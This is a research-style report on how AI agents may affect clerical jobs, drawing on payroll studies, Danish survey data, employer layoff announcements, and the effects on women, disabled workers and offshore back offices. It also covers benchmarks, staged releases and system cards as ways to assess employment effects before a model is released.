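The most widely discussed evidence that AI is affecting jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups using the 2023 exposure scores described earlier.

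Overall employment in these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest ($0.89/1.10 \approx 0.81$). Older workers had no comparable gap.

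Employers seem to have created the gap by hiring less. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell after 2022, by at least as much as in less exposed jobs. People who would otherwise have been hired lose out, and they don't appear in any count of layoffs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people tended to hand whole tasks to Claude, and showed no similar decline where people mostly worked through tasks with it. This is the part of the study most relevant to agents, which are designed to be handed whole tasks. However, the handed-over tasks in the data also include ordinary chatbot requests, such as asking for a whole letter.

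The 19% figure covers software developers as well as clerks, but two findings suggest that clerical jobs follow the same pattern. The gap also appears in occupations where few workers have degrees, where it extends to workers up to age 30, and in occupations that people can't easily do from home. The exposed jobs in this last group include tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists.

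*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Many entry-level secretarial jobs require only a high school diploma, so these graduates are not typical clerks, but some may now be competing for office jobs that don't need a degree.

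### Studies that find little effect

The Budget Lab at Yale University measures how quickly the mix of occupations in the whole US workforce is changing and how long people from exposed jobs stay unemployed. If AI were displacing workers on a large scale, both should rise. Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, reports that the mix was not changing fast enough to indicate a major shift, and that people from exposed jobs were not unemployed for longer than before. The Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

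SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reached a similar conclusion from unemployment rates. Since 2022, the rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points for the least exposed.

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations exposed to AI, including office clerks. The researchers linked the answers to official records to compare how pay and hours had changed since ChatGPT's release for workers who used chatbots and those who didn't, and for workplaces that encouraged their use and those that didn't.

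They found no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. The results for individual occupations, including clerks, were also close to zero but much less precise.

Early-career employment also declined in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but such declines were no more common at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated that chatbots could account for at most 0.14 percentage points of the roughly 0.6-point fall in the share of young workers, or less than a quarter. They multiplied the proportion of workplaces that encouraged chatbots, about 43%, by the largest effect consistent with the data, a fall of 0.33 points.

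About 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even when their employers did nothing to support it, so the study can only compare more AI use with less, not with none. It would also miss employers who stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

### Why the results differ

Some of these results don't conflict. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. If those jobs had kept pace with the others, the age group would have had about 12% more jobs ($0.57 \times 0.21 \approx 0.12$). For the whole sample, that is at most 1.2% more jobs over three and a half years. A loss that small could easily go unnoticed in the national figures the Yale Budget Lab follows.

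Brookings, a research institute in Washington, notes that the main monthly survey of US households is much smaller than ADP's records, which makes it hard to study narrow age groups with the survey. ADP's records, however, overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with a larger national survey for 2022 to 2024. Among young workers, employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 13 percentage points lower than in the least exposed fifth in ADP's records, but only 2 points lower in the survey, a gap that could be due to chance. Results from the two sources were similar for professional, information and financial services. They differed most in education, health and public administration, where many clerks work for schools, hospitals and councils. The 19% shortfall may therefore be too large for clerical jobs nationally.

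Other events also affected exposed jobs. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, the pandemic disrupted education, and remote work may have made employers less willing to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations using firms with records back to 2018. They estimated how much lower employment growth was for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and then adjusted for other differences between the occupations:

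| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

The last figure is not statistically significant. Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference, but this is hard to interpret. AI may be especially good at the knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes some of AI's effect. Or employers may have cut back on graduates for reasons unrelated to AI.

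Interest rates look like a weak explanation in this table, but the measure is based on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office jobs.

Timing raises another doubt. Brookings describes a study in which job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations than in others, but the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In ADP's records, young workers in exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, but by November 2022 they were back to about their position in 2018 and 2019. The gap continued to widen for more than three years after that, so a return to normal doesn't fully explain it.

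Offshoring can also look like automation in national figures. The chief executive of Sequel.io, a webinar company, told the Associated Press that AI could not replace her executive assistant, who works remotely from El Salvador through a firm that supplies Latin American staff mainly to US technology companies. If an American had held such a job before, US statistics would show one fewer secretary, even though a person still did the work. The gap also appears among jobs that people can't do from home, which suggests that offshoring doesn't fully explain it, but offshoring may still matter for secretaries.

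There is also little research on clerical workers specifically. A researcher featured in the University of Iowa's *Few studies have examined the impact of AI* rarely found more than a handful of studies on office and clerical workers in any year. Most of the evidence therefore comes from broad groups of workers, in which a filing clerk and a programmer may count as equally exposed to AI.

### Assistance is not delegation

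Experiments in real workplaces show that AI can make office staff faster, but most of these experiments test tools that help a person with a task. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats with customers. The worker decided what to send. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less experienced workers gained the most.

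If the number of customers' problems stayed the same, the company would need about 13% fewer hours of work ($1/1.15 \approx 0.87$), but it would still need a person in every conversation. If an agent instead handled 40% of the conversations from start to finish, the saving in hours could approach 40%, less the time spent checking its work and fixing its mistakes.

An AI assistant that helps newcomers catch up makes them more useful to an employer, while an agent may take over the simple cases they would have learned from. The customer support experiment is therefore good evidence about assistance, but it can't be used to predict what happens when a company delegates the work to an agent.

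In the Danish survey, 19% of workers in workplaces that encouraged chatbots and provided their own tools and training reported saving more than an hour a day. Among all chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, some of which were new, such as checking AI's output. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, particularly IT support and, to some extent, clerical work. They suggest that chatbots may help newcomers with skills they lack.

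Deanna Danger, an executive assistant at Vanderbilt University in the United States, described a similar change to the Associated Press. She used to take notes during meetings and now leaves this to Copilot and ChatGPT. Some work that took her hours now takes less than five minutes, and she uses the time to take part in the meetings. AI now does one of her tasks entirely, but the university still employs her as an assistant.

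### Employers' announcements

Several companies have linked job cuts to AI, and some later changed their minds. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. This was an estimate of workload, not a count of job losses. In May 2025 its chief executive said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of the service. Klarna began recruiting people again but kept the assistant.

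Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 call centre jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls, but the union said calls were increasing. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised, admitting that the jobs had not been redundant.

These cases show that announcements can be an unreliable measure of displacement. They also involved software that answered messages or phone calls, not agents that operate office programs through the screen. The bank's reversal shows the risk of cutting jobs before measuring the change in workload, but it is weak evidence of whether an agent could do a payroll clerk's work.

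Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January 2026, bringing the total since October 2025 to more than 30,000. The cuts coincided with heavy spending on AI, and many people suspected a connection, but Rogelberg reports that Amazon attributed them to reducing bureaucracy.

Companies may have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, a practice critics call "AI washing". Investors may prefer to hear that a company is modernising rather than that it hired too many people. Employers attributed about 55,000 US job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of all reported cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. They attributed 245,000 to market and economic conditions.

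The same count can also miss jobs that AI did replace. It depends on the reason an employer gives for a cut, and a company that stops hiring data entry clerks has no cut to report. The ADP records suggest that reduced hiring is the main change so far, so announced layoffs could remain small even if AI had a much larger effect.

In a global business survey by S&P Global, the share of firms reporting job losses from AI over the previous 12 months was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting gains. Administration and office support were among the roles that firms reduced, though most firms said their main aim was productivity, not a smaller workforce. These shares count firms rather than jobs, so a company that lost one receptionist has the same weight as one that closed a large back office.

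To verify an employer's claim, researchers would need its staffing figures by occupation before and after the change. They would also need to know whether it had moved the work to contractors or another country, and whether the same employees were now doing different jobs.

### How much could be due to computer-use agents?

The timing suggests that agents caused little of the change in the published data. In ADP's records, the shortfall for young workers had reached 15% by July 2025, a month before GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 later completed only about half of the commands that blind users gave it in ordinary office programs, so the weaker agents that came before it probably could not have replaced many workers. Agents might have contributed to the later increase from 15% to 19%, but so might chatbots, other software and a weak market for new hires.

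For the same reason, the studies that found no effect can't show whether current agents will replace clerks. The Danish data end in December 2024, before OpenAI introduced Operator. The Australian data end in February 2026 and the ADP data in June, when the best agent completed only about a fifth of the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0. The agents that did almost perfectly on short tasks in Excel and Word came out later. Employers also need time to buy and test them and to reorganise the work.

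The larger problem is that employment records don't show which tools an employer uses. ADP's firms are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match them with data on AI adoption. They instead compared states by Claude use relative to the size of the labour force. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the highest use, and fell least in those with the lowest. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but the states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have. People also use Claude for far more than operating a computer.

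To isolate the effect of agents, researchers would need an equivalent of AT&T's switching dates, such as the date each office handed invoice entry to agents. They could then compare clerical hiring, hours and outsourcing at those offices with the figures for similar offices that had not yet switched. Some of this information probably exists in companies' software accounts and payrolls, but employers would have to let researchers link the two.

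## Who gains and who loses?

Employers and their customers will probably gain most from clerical agents, and AI companies will too if they can keep their prices high. The biggest losers would be clerks with little savings, few transferable skills and few other employers nearby, most of whom are women. Disabled workers could gain or lose. An agent can help a blind lawyer complete an inaccessible expenses form, but it can also do the payroll job that a blind clerk depends on.

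### Who could cope with losing a clerical job?

A 30-year-old with savings in a large city can wait for a good offer after losing a job. A 58-year-old with no savings in a small town may have to take whatever comes up. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a Brookings analysis, estimated this difference for 356 occupations that cover about 96% of US workers. Their index of "adaptive capacity" has four parts:

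- Savings: people with money in the bank can search for longer and find a job that suits them better.
- Transferable skills: these count for more if growing occupations use them.
- Age: after the Great Recession, people aged 55 to 64 who had lost a job were about 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44.
- Local job market: changing jobs costs people less in densely populated areas.

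The researchers combined this index with the 2023 exposure scores described earlier. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, such as software development and law. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, were in the lowest quarter for this capacity. Most of them were office clerks, secretaries and receptionists, and 86% were women.

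Of the highly exposed workers, 16% are in that lowest group, compared with the roughly one quarter expected if exposure and capacity were unrelated. Exposed workers are therefore better placed than average, but clerks are the main exception. They make up a larger share of workers in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois.

The size of the vulnerable group is uncertain. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) puts it at 3.3 million, or 2.5% of workers, in another version of the analysis. The index also gives everyone in an occupation the same score, although one secretary may have a paid-off house and another may have debts.

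It may also be too optimistic about clerks. The evidence behind it comes mostly from local job losses, after which people could look for similar work elsewhere. Agents can do many kinds of office work, so clerks who lose their jobs may find less similar work to move into.

### Women, and countries that sell office work

Women hold about 71% of US office and administrative jobs, based on Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025, so any fall in clerical employment would affect women more than men. The ILO found a similar pattern internationally in a 2026 brief, with occupations held mostly by women almost twice as likely to be exposed to generative AI as those held mostly by men.

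Exposure also rises with national income. According to a summary of the ILO's *Generative AI and Jobs*, 11% of jobs in low-income countries are exposed, compared with 34% in wealthy ones. But these averages don't show how much a country depends on selling office work abroad, as the Philippines and India do. Figures on how agents have affected back-office jobs in either country are hard to find, so the likely effect has to be estimated from costs.

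Low wages give these workers some protection. The earlier cost calculation used a ten-minute task with a four-minute check and 10% of results wrong. For a US clerk at $24 an hour, the agent saves $1.83 per task. Assuming a back-office worker abroad costs $6 an hour, the task costs $1.00 by hand and about $0.67 with the agent, a saving of 33 cents. With a model that costs $2.90 per attempt, using the agent would cost more than three times as much as doing the task by hand.

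This protection will weaken if agents become cheaper or need less checking. A company that buys millions of such tasks may also decide that saving 33 cents on each is worthwhile. Workers in Manila or Bangalore would then lose their jobs, while much of the saving would go to companies and customers in richer countries. The Philippine or Indian government would have to support those workers but could not tax most of the saving.

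### The jobs disabled people have

About 8.0 million disabled Americans had jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People with a Disability* (2026). Of these, 11.9%, or about 955,000 people, were in office and administrative occupations, compared with 10.0% of other workers. The share was 17.1% among disabled women and 6.9% among disabled men.

Disabled workers are somewhat more likely than others to do clerical work. *AI and the Disappearance of Accessible Work* (2025), a review of the situation in the UK, makes the stronger claim that disabled people rely disproportionately on desk jobs, which AI is eliminating. The US figures support this only for clerical jobs. Disabled American workers are less likely than others to be in management and the professions (37.5% compared with 43.9%), where many of the other desk jobs are.

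Losing a clerical job may also harm disabled workers more than others. About 40% of them are 55 or older, compared with 22% of other workers, and their unemployment rate is twice as high. Recruitment software can make finding another job even harder. The ILO Global Business and Disability Network's *Artificial Intelligence and the Employment of Persons with Disabilities* (2025) cites a study in which AI screening tools ranked CVs lower when they mentioned disability-related awards or scholarships.

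Home working has recently brought more disabled people into jobs. In 2025, 12.8% of disabled workers did all their hours from home, compared with 10.4% of other workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People at work by telework status and selected characteristics, 2025 Annual Averages*. *Work from Home and Disability Employment* (Bloom, Dahl and Rooth, 2026) compared 86 groups of occupations before and after the pandemic. It measured the growth of home working among people without disabilities, so that demand from disabled workers would not distort the result. Each additional percentage point of home working raised full-time employment of people with physical disabilities by 1.0%. The growth of home working explained 68% to 85% of the total rise in their full-time employment.

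Agents could threaten some of these gains, because many jobs that people can do entirely from home consist largely of computer work. But these jobs can also depend on phone calls, judgement or knowledge of particular clients, so working from home is only a rough sign of exposure to automation.

There is little direct evidence on how automation affects disabled workers, and the most detailed study concerns factory robots. *Automation and Disability* (Vu and Yin, 2026) estimates that robots reduced employment between 1993 and 2014 by 3.4 percentage points among disabled workers and 3.7 points among other workers, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimated reduction was 5.5 points for people with sensory impairments, and there was no significant effect for people with cognitive difficulties. Vu and Yin conclude that the type of impairment matters because it affects which tasks people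 do. Agents take over different tasks from robots, so the groups most affected may also be different.

### Agents as a workplace accommodation

A workplace accommodation is a change that lets a disabled person do a job, such as different hours or a screen reader. An agent could be one too, if it operates a program that the employee can't. In 2024, WorkArena++, a set of office tasks for testing agents, raised the prospect of new job opportunities.

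Disabled workers already use other AI tools this way. In *Working with the Machine*, a study for the American Foundation for the Blind, Shock and Silverman (2026) surveyed 1,374 workers, 57% of them disabled. About a third of the disabled workers used AI at work to describe images or other visual information, and a quarter used it for captions, compared with 13% and 14% of the others. The survey ran from July to October 2025, and 72% of respondents to the wider study had a degree, so it is weak evidence about typical clerks or current agents.

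Employers' rules can make these tools useless. One employee wanted AI descriptions of screens that contained contact details, but was not supposed to upload such details to an AI tool. "My accommodation is no longer valid," the employee wrote. Another could get AI transcripts of meetings only if the person running the meeting had the right permissions. An agent that works from screenshots would run into the same privacy rules, since a payroll screen shows names, addresses and salaries.

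Some people are blocked at the hiring stage. A blind candidate took an automated language test that warned against having other applications open, so the candidate closed the screen reader and paid a friend to click the buttons. A test with that rule would presumably forbid a computer-use agent too.

Cost is less of an obstacle. The Washington State Department of Services for the Blind's *Artificial Intelligence and Impacts on Employment for People with Disabilities* (2025) cites an estimate that most accommodations cost under $500. At $0.17 per task, an agent that did 24 hours' worth of ten-minute tasks each week would cost about $1,300 a year, which is more than most accommodations but small compared with a salary.

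### One clerk, two outcomes

Suppose a firm has enough payroll work for four clerks, each working 40 hours a week. As in the earlier payroll example, 60% of the work is entering hours, issuing payslips and updating records. A blind clerk applies for one of the four jobs. The payroll program is badly labelled, and she needs about 2.3 times as long as a sighted clerk to use it, the ratio in the A11y-CUA study.

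Without an agent, she would need 55 hours a week for the tasks in that program and 16 for the rest of the job, which is more than she could do in a normal week. Now suppose an agent does the tasks in the program. Checking its work takes a sighted clerk four hours a week and takes her about nine, so she finishes the whole job in 25 hours. In the first outcome, the firm hires her and she earns $40,000 a year.

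This works only if she can check the entries herself, for instance in an accessible spreadsheet. It also leaves her with 15 spare hours, which make the second outcome possible.

If the firm gives the agent to everyone, a sighted clerk can finish the same job in 20 hours, and the firm needs two clerks instead of four. With the agent, the blind clerk can do about 80% as much in a week as her sighted colleagues, up from 56%, but she may not get either of the two remaining jobs.

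The first outcome is more likely to last when inaccessible software is a small part of someone's job. A blind social worker may spend three hours a week on case records and the rest of her time with clients. An agent that handles the records removes a barrier without replacing her. About 88% of disabled workers have jobs outside office and administrative support, so more disabled workers might gain from agents in this way than lose clerical jobs.

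Agents could also help people who are out of work. About 643,000 disabled Americans aged 16 to 64 were unemployed in 2025, and another 576,000 wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. Inaccessible software is one of many barriers they face, so agents could probably help far fewer than the full 1.2 million find work.

### Who keeps the savings?

In the second outcome, the firm no longer pays two clerks. Suppose each cost $50,000 a year, including $40,000 in pay. The agent does about 30,000 ten-minute tasks a year, and the price per task decides how much of the saving goes to the AI company:

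| Per year | $0.17 per task | $2.90 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Employment costs saved | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Paid to the AI company | $5,100 | $87,000 |
| Left for the firm and its customers | $94,900 | $13,000 |
| Pay lost by the two clerks until they find work | $80,000 | $80,000 |

These prices are for models that scored the same in Artificial Analysis's office test, so a firm would have good reason to choose the cheaper one. Competition between AI companies should therefore leave most of the saving with employers. If only one AI company had a reliable enough agent, it could charge much more. The AI company also has to pay for computing out of its fee, so the fee is not all profit.

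The employer may not keep its share for long either. Once its rivals use agents too, competition may force it to pass the saving on to customers through lower prices. The two clerks who keep their jobs could end up better or worse paid, depending on how much expertise their remaining tasks require.

Taxpayers may bear some of the cost. Vu and Yin cite figures showing that only about 28% of new recipients of US disability insurance return to work over several years, so a disabled clerk who goes onto these benefits after losing a job may never work again.

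### Cheaper services or compensation?

One argument against compensating displaced clerks is that everyone, including the clerks, gains from cheaper services. A small shop that could never afford a bookkeeper might now get proper accounts, and disabled customers might get forms processed faster. Governments also didn't compensate everyone who lost work to earlier office software, and compensation could discourage employers from adopting useful tools.

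The weakness of this argument is that the gains are spread thinly, while the losses are concentrated on the clerks who lose their jobs. Even a large saving on payroll barely reduces a company's total costs, so a clerk who loses $40,000 a year won't make that up through slightly cheaper groceries. A social worker's easier access to case records doesn't replace any of the clerk's income either.

Economists sometimes count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. Over five years, the firm in the example saves about $475,000 with the cheaper model. If both clerks find work after six months at 10% less pay, they lose $76,000 between them. If neither works again, they lose $400,000.

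The winners could afford to compensate the clerks in both cases, but doing so costs five times as much when the clerks can't adapt. With the expensive model, the firm saves only $65,000 over five years. That would cover most of the smaller loss but only about a sixth of the larger one, and the rest would have to come from the AI company or from taxes. None of these sums includes the loss of independence or purpose that may come with losing a job.

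Retraining would reduce the need for compensation if it got people back into work quickly. Good results for displaced office workers are scarce. The closest figures come from US vocational rehabilitation, a public service that helps disabled people find and keep jobs. State programmes across the country served about 819,000 people between July 2021 and June 2023, and 231,000 of them received training, according to the Washington State Department of Services for the Blind. In a later one-year group, 48.7% achieved a measurable gain in skills, which could mean a qualification rather than a job.

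The same paper cites a study of young adults leaving the service, in which 49% of those with autism and 44% of those with other disabilities had jobs. These figures can't show how much the service achieved without a comparison with similar people who received no help. They are even less useful for judging the prospects of a 58-year-old secretary, since older workers are less likely to retrain or move.

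Support also has to reach the right people. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) imagined a $10 billion retraining fund for the occupations that appeared most exposed in records of AI conversations. About 39% of the money would have gone to occupations that were not among the most exposed once the researchers adjusted the records to match the whole workforce. Computing and mathematical jobs, for example, generated 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude but make up 3.4% of US employment.

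Manning and colleagues suggest using their index to direct help to workers who would struggle most after losing their jobs. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, a policy brief from an AI governance research centre, also recommends tracking how workers move between jobs and widening access to the gains from AI. But a scheme for displaced workers would miss people whom employers never hired. It would not help the blind clerk in the example if the firm adopted agents before she applied and so never hired her.

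## Can these effects be assessed before deployment?

Before releasing an agent, a developer can test whether it does office tasks to an employer's standard and whether disabled people can use it safely, but not how many clerks will lose work, because that depends on future prices and on decisions employers haven't made yet. A developer could measure some of the effect on jobs early through a staged release, but OpenAI and Anthropic concentrate on other risks when they release a model, and the law rarely requires more.

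### Why it is hard to know in advance

David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can't easily predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to change.

A developer about to release an agent that runs payrolls could still add an approval step or rebuild the controls for screen readers within weeks, but it doesn't know who will buy the agent. Five years later the effect on clerks may be obvious, but by then firms may have connected other systems to the agent and lost the people who could run the payroll without it.

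A change in price can make a forecast wrong. *Burning the Bridge* (2026), a paper on agents and national economies, cites a fall in the price of using a model with roughly GPT-3.5's score on a general knowledge test, from $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. The price of running an agent may change differently. But in the earlier ten-minute task, cutting the fee from $2.90 to $0.17 raised the longest check that was still worthwhile from under two minutes to more than eight. An assessor who knew only the higher fee would have expected far fewer employers to use the agent.

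Employers' choices matter just as much. In the example of the four payroll clerks, the employer could respond to the same agent by hiring a blind clerk or by eliminating two jobs, and no test of the agent could show which.

Accessibility is easier to assess. Before anyone buys the product, a developer can check whether a screen reader can reach the "Approve payment" button, because the result doesn't depend on the market.

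### Tests on real work

Two well-known benchmarks compare AI's work with a professional's. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. In one task, the AI takes the role of a government service representative and answers a question about a retirement savings plan. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers completed for clients on the online marketplace Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

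| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, devised by experts | 240, from real projects |
| Usual output | Text and office documents | Video, audio, designs and 3D models |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best result against professionals | 74% as good or better (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% as good or better (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

GDPval is much closer to clerical work, but its 74% score doesn't mean that AI could do 74% of an office job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that each task comes with all the information it needs, apart from what the AI can find on the web. The instructions don't change midway, and there are no irrelevant files to sort through. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that people delegate more tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking,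 not that whole jobs disappear.

The 74% figure is also old. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* tests newer models on GDPval tasks, but it ranks them against one another, using a rating system like the one in chess. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, narrowly ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The scale fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points, and Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over it means the judge should prefer Opus 5.5's work about 82% of the time. The ratings don't measure how often that work would match a professional's.

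The Remote Labor Index provides little evidence about clerks, because it tests projects such as animations and engagement ring designs, which few clerks work on. It also leaves out projects that require direct contact with a client. But its results show how quickly an assessment can go out of date. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) reported that the best agents automated less than 3% of projects. Nine months later, the best score had risen about sixfold, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

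Even when an agent succeeds, it may not save money. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 ($150/0.158), while the freelancers' projects were worth an average of $633. Many attempts probably cost less than the limit, so the real figure may be much lower.

Good grading takes time, which is a problem when a test must finish before a release. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge adjusted to match their verdicts on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but a regulator who relied on its scores would have greatly overestimated how much work AI could do.

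### Benchmarks as early warnings

Some researchers present their benchmarks as a way to anticipate displacement. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tests agents on 960 workflows from 55 digital industries. Experts based these workflows on work they had already delivered. The paper predicts in its impact statement that the results will help policymakers, employers and workers prepare, especially for changes in entry-level jobs. So far, the best agents complete only a small fraction of the tasks.

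*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim in its ethics statement but measures something different. In its test, an agent gets millions of similar items and a budget far too small to send each one to a large AI model. The agent has to find a cheaper method, such as writing a program or training a small model, and apply it to all the items.

One task is to judge how well 2.6 million products match shoppers' searches. Having Claude Opus 5 judge each pair of search and product separately would have cost an estimated $17,273. The model instead built a cheaper method that did the whole job for $26, but the score fell from 0.61 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect. At $24 an hour, a clerk who took ten seconds per pair would cost about $175,000.

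This is useful because it tests cost and quality together, and cost often decides whether an employer automates a job. Of the 60 runs, 48 scored clearly below the same model's result when it handled items one at a time. On the task most like data entry, copying details such as a product's material from its listing, the best score was only 0.46, so an office that needs accurate records would have to check the output extensively before using it.

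A benchmark can serve as an early warning only if its scores tend to rise before hiring falls. None of these benchmarks is old enough for anyone to have shown that.

### Records from earlier models

A developer can also examine which tasks customers delegate to its existing models. *Burning the Bridge* cites a September 2025 report in which Anthropic classified 77% of a sample of conversations from its business customers as automation. That figure is a share of conversations, not of jobs or hours. An office that processes 10,000 receipts with Claude in a week adds thousands of conversations to the data, but 1,000 offices that enter their receipts by hand add none.

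To measure how much work a country has delegated, researchers would need representative records of completed tasks, the price paid for each and what a person would have charged. Exposure scores can help them decide which activities to measure first, but can't replace those records.

Other sources cover more than one developer's customers. Borri and colleagues gave each firm a score called its agentic beta, and found that firms scoring one standard deviation higher were 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in their official financial filings over the next six months. The score could help researchers predict which firms will take an interest in agents, but a firm that mentions agents in a filing may not cut any jobs.

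OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, found that demand for freelance work was shifting as AI use grew. AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. A developer could use such data when planning its next release. But the data describe freelancers, and they can't show the effects of a new agent that can handle tasks the old one couldn't.

### Forecasts

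A forecast can include effects that a test leaves out, such as falling prices and growing demand, but its results depend heavily on its assumptions. In the earlier bookkeeping example, an agent that took 40% of clerks' work could raise employment by 4% or cut it by 38%, depending on its fees and how customers responded to lower prices.

The timing of these effects is also uncertain. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter about AI and the economy, describes a theory that automation will arrive later than people expect but then spread faster. If that is right, few job losses in the first year would be poor evidence that clerical jobs are safe.

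A developer could still publish a few scenarios and state what it would expect in each. For example, it might predict that firms using its agent will advertise 20% fewer payroll jobs within a year. Others could then check the prediction and judge how far to trust the developer's next one.

### Staged release with a comparison group

The best way to measure an agent's effect on jobs is to give it to some offices before others. Suppose 100 offices want a new agent. The developer picks 50 at random to start now and asks the rest to wait six months. Any later difference between the two groups is probably due to the agent, unless the waiting offices buy a rival product.

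Changes in clerical hours would show up much sooner than changes in hiring. If the change in hours normally varies between offices with a standard deviation of about 15%, this trial would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 8% or more. At the 8% annual rate of openings among bank tellers, each group of 500 clerks would have about 20 vacancies in six months. Even if the agent halved that number to ten, the difference could be due to chance. A larger or longer trial could show whether the agent had reduced hiring.

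A trial of this kind would not count the jobs lost at rival firms that didn't take part, and it would end before most employers had reorganised their work.

Developers already release some models in stages, but not in a way that allows such comparisons. *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a limited group of organisations received GPT-6 Astra first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. A gap of days may be long enough to find technical faults, but not to see whether employers stop hiring clerks.

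### Trials with disabled users

Accessibility trials are smaller and quicker. Most of those described earlier had between eight and 16 participants, enough to find serious faults, such as an agent that falls silent while it works. A developer would need more participants to compare completion rates. If 40 people each did six tasks with the agent and six with their usual assistive technology, the trial could detect a difference of roughly ten percentage points.

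There is a precedent for testing with disabled users before a wide release. In 2023, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people spent several months testing a tool that OpenAI had developed with the app Be My Eyes to describe images using GPT-4. OpenAI made image input widely available in ChatGPT only afterwards.

Volunteers for such trials may be more confident with technology than most disabled people, so a developer would have to recruit beginners deliberately. A short trial also can't show whether companies will later use the agent as an excuse to leave their websites inaccessible.

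### What developers check before release

AI companies publish a system card with most major models, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, runs to more than 190 pages. It has chapters on catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, agent safety, and the model's alignment and welfare. None of its headings concerns employment or accessibility. It includes GDPval-AA and OSWorld 2.0 as tests of capability, but doesn't discuss whose work they resemble.

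The card does assess whether Opus 5 could replace one group of workers, Anthropic's own research scientists and engineers. Anthropic concludes that the model is not close to doing so. It assesses this because a model that could do their work might speed up AI development dangerously, not because they might lose their jobs.

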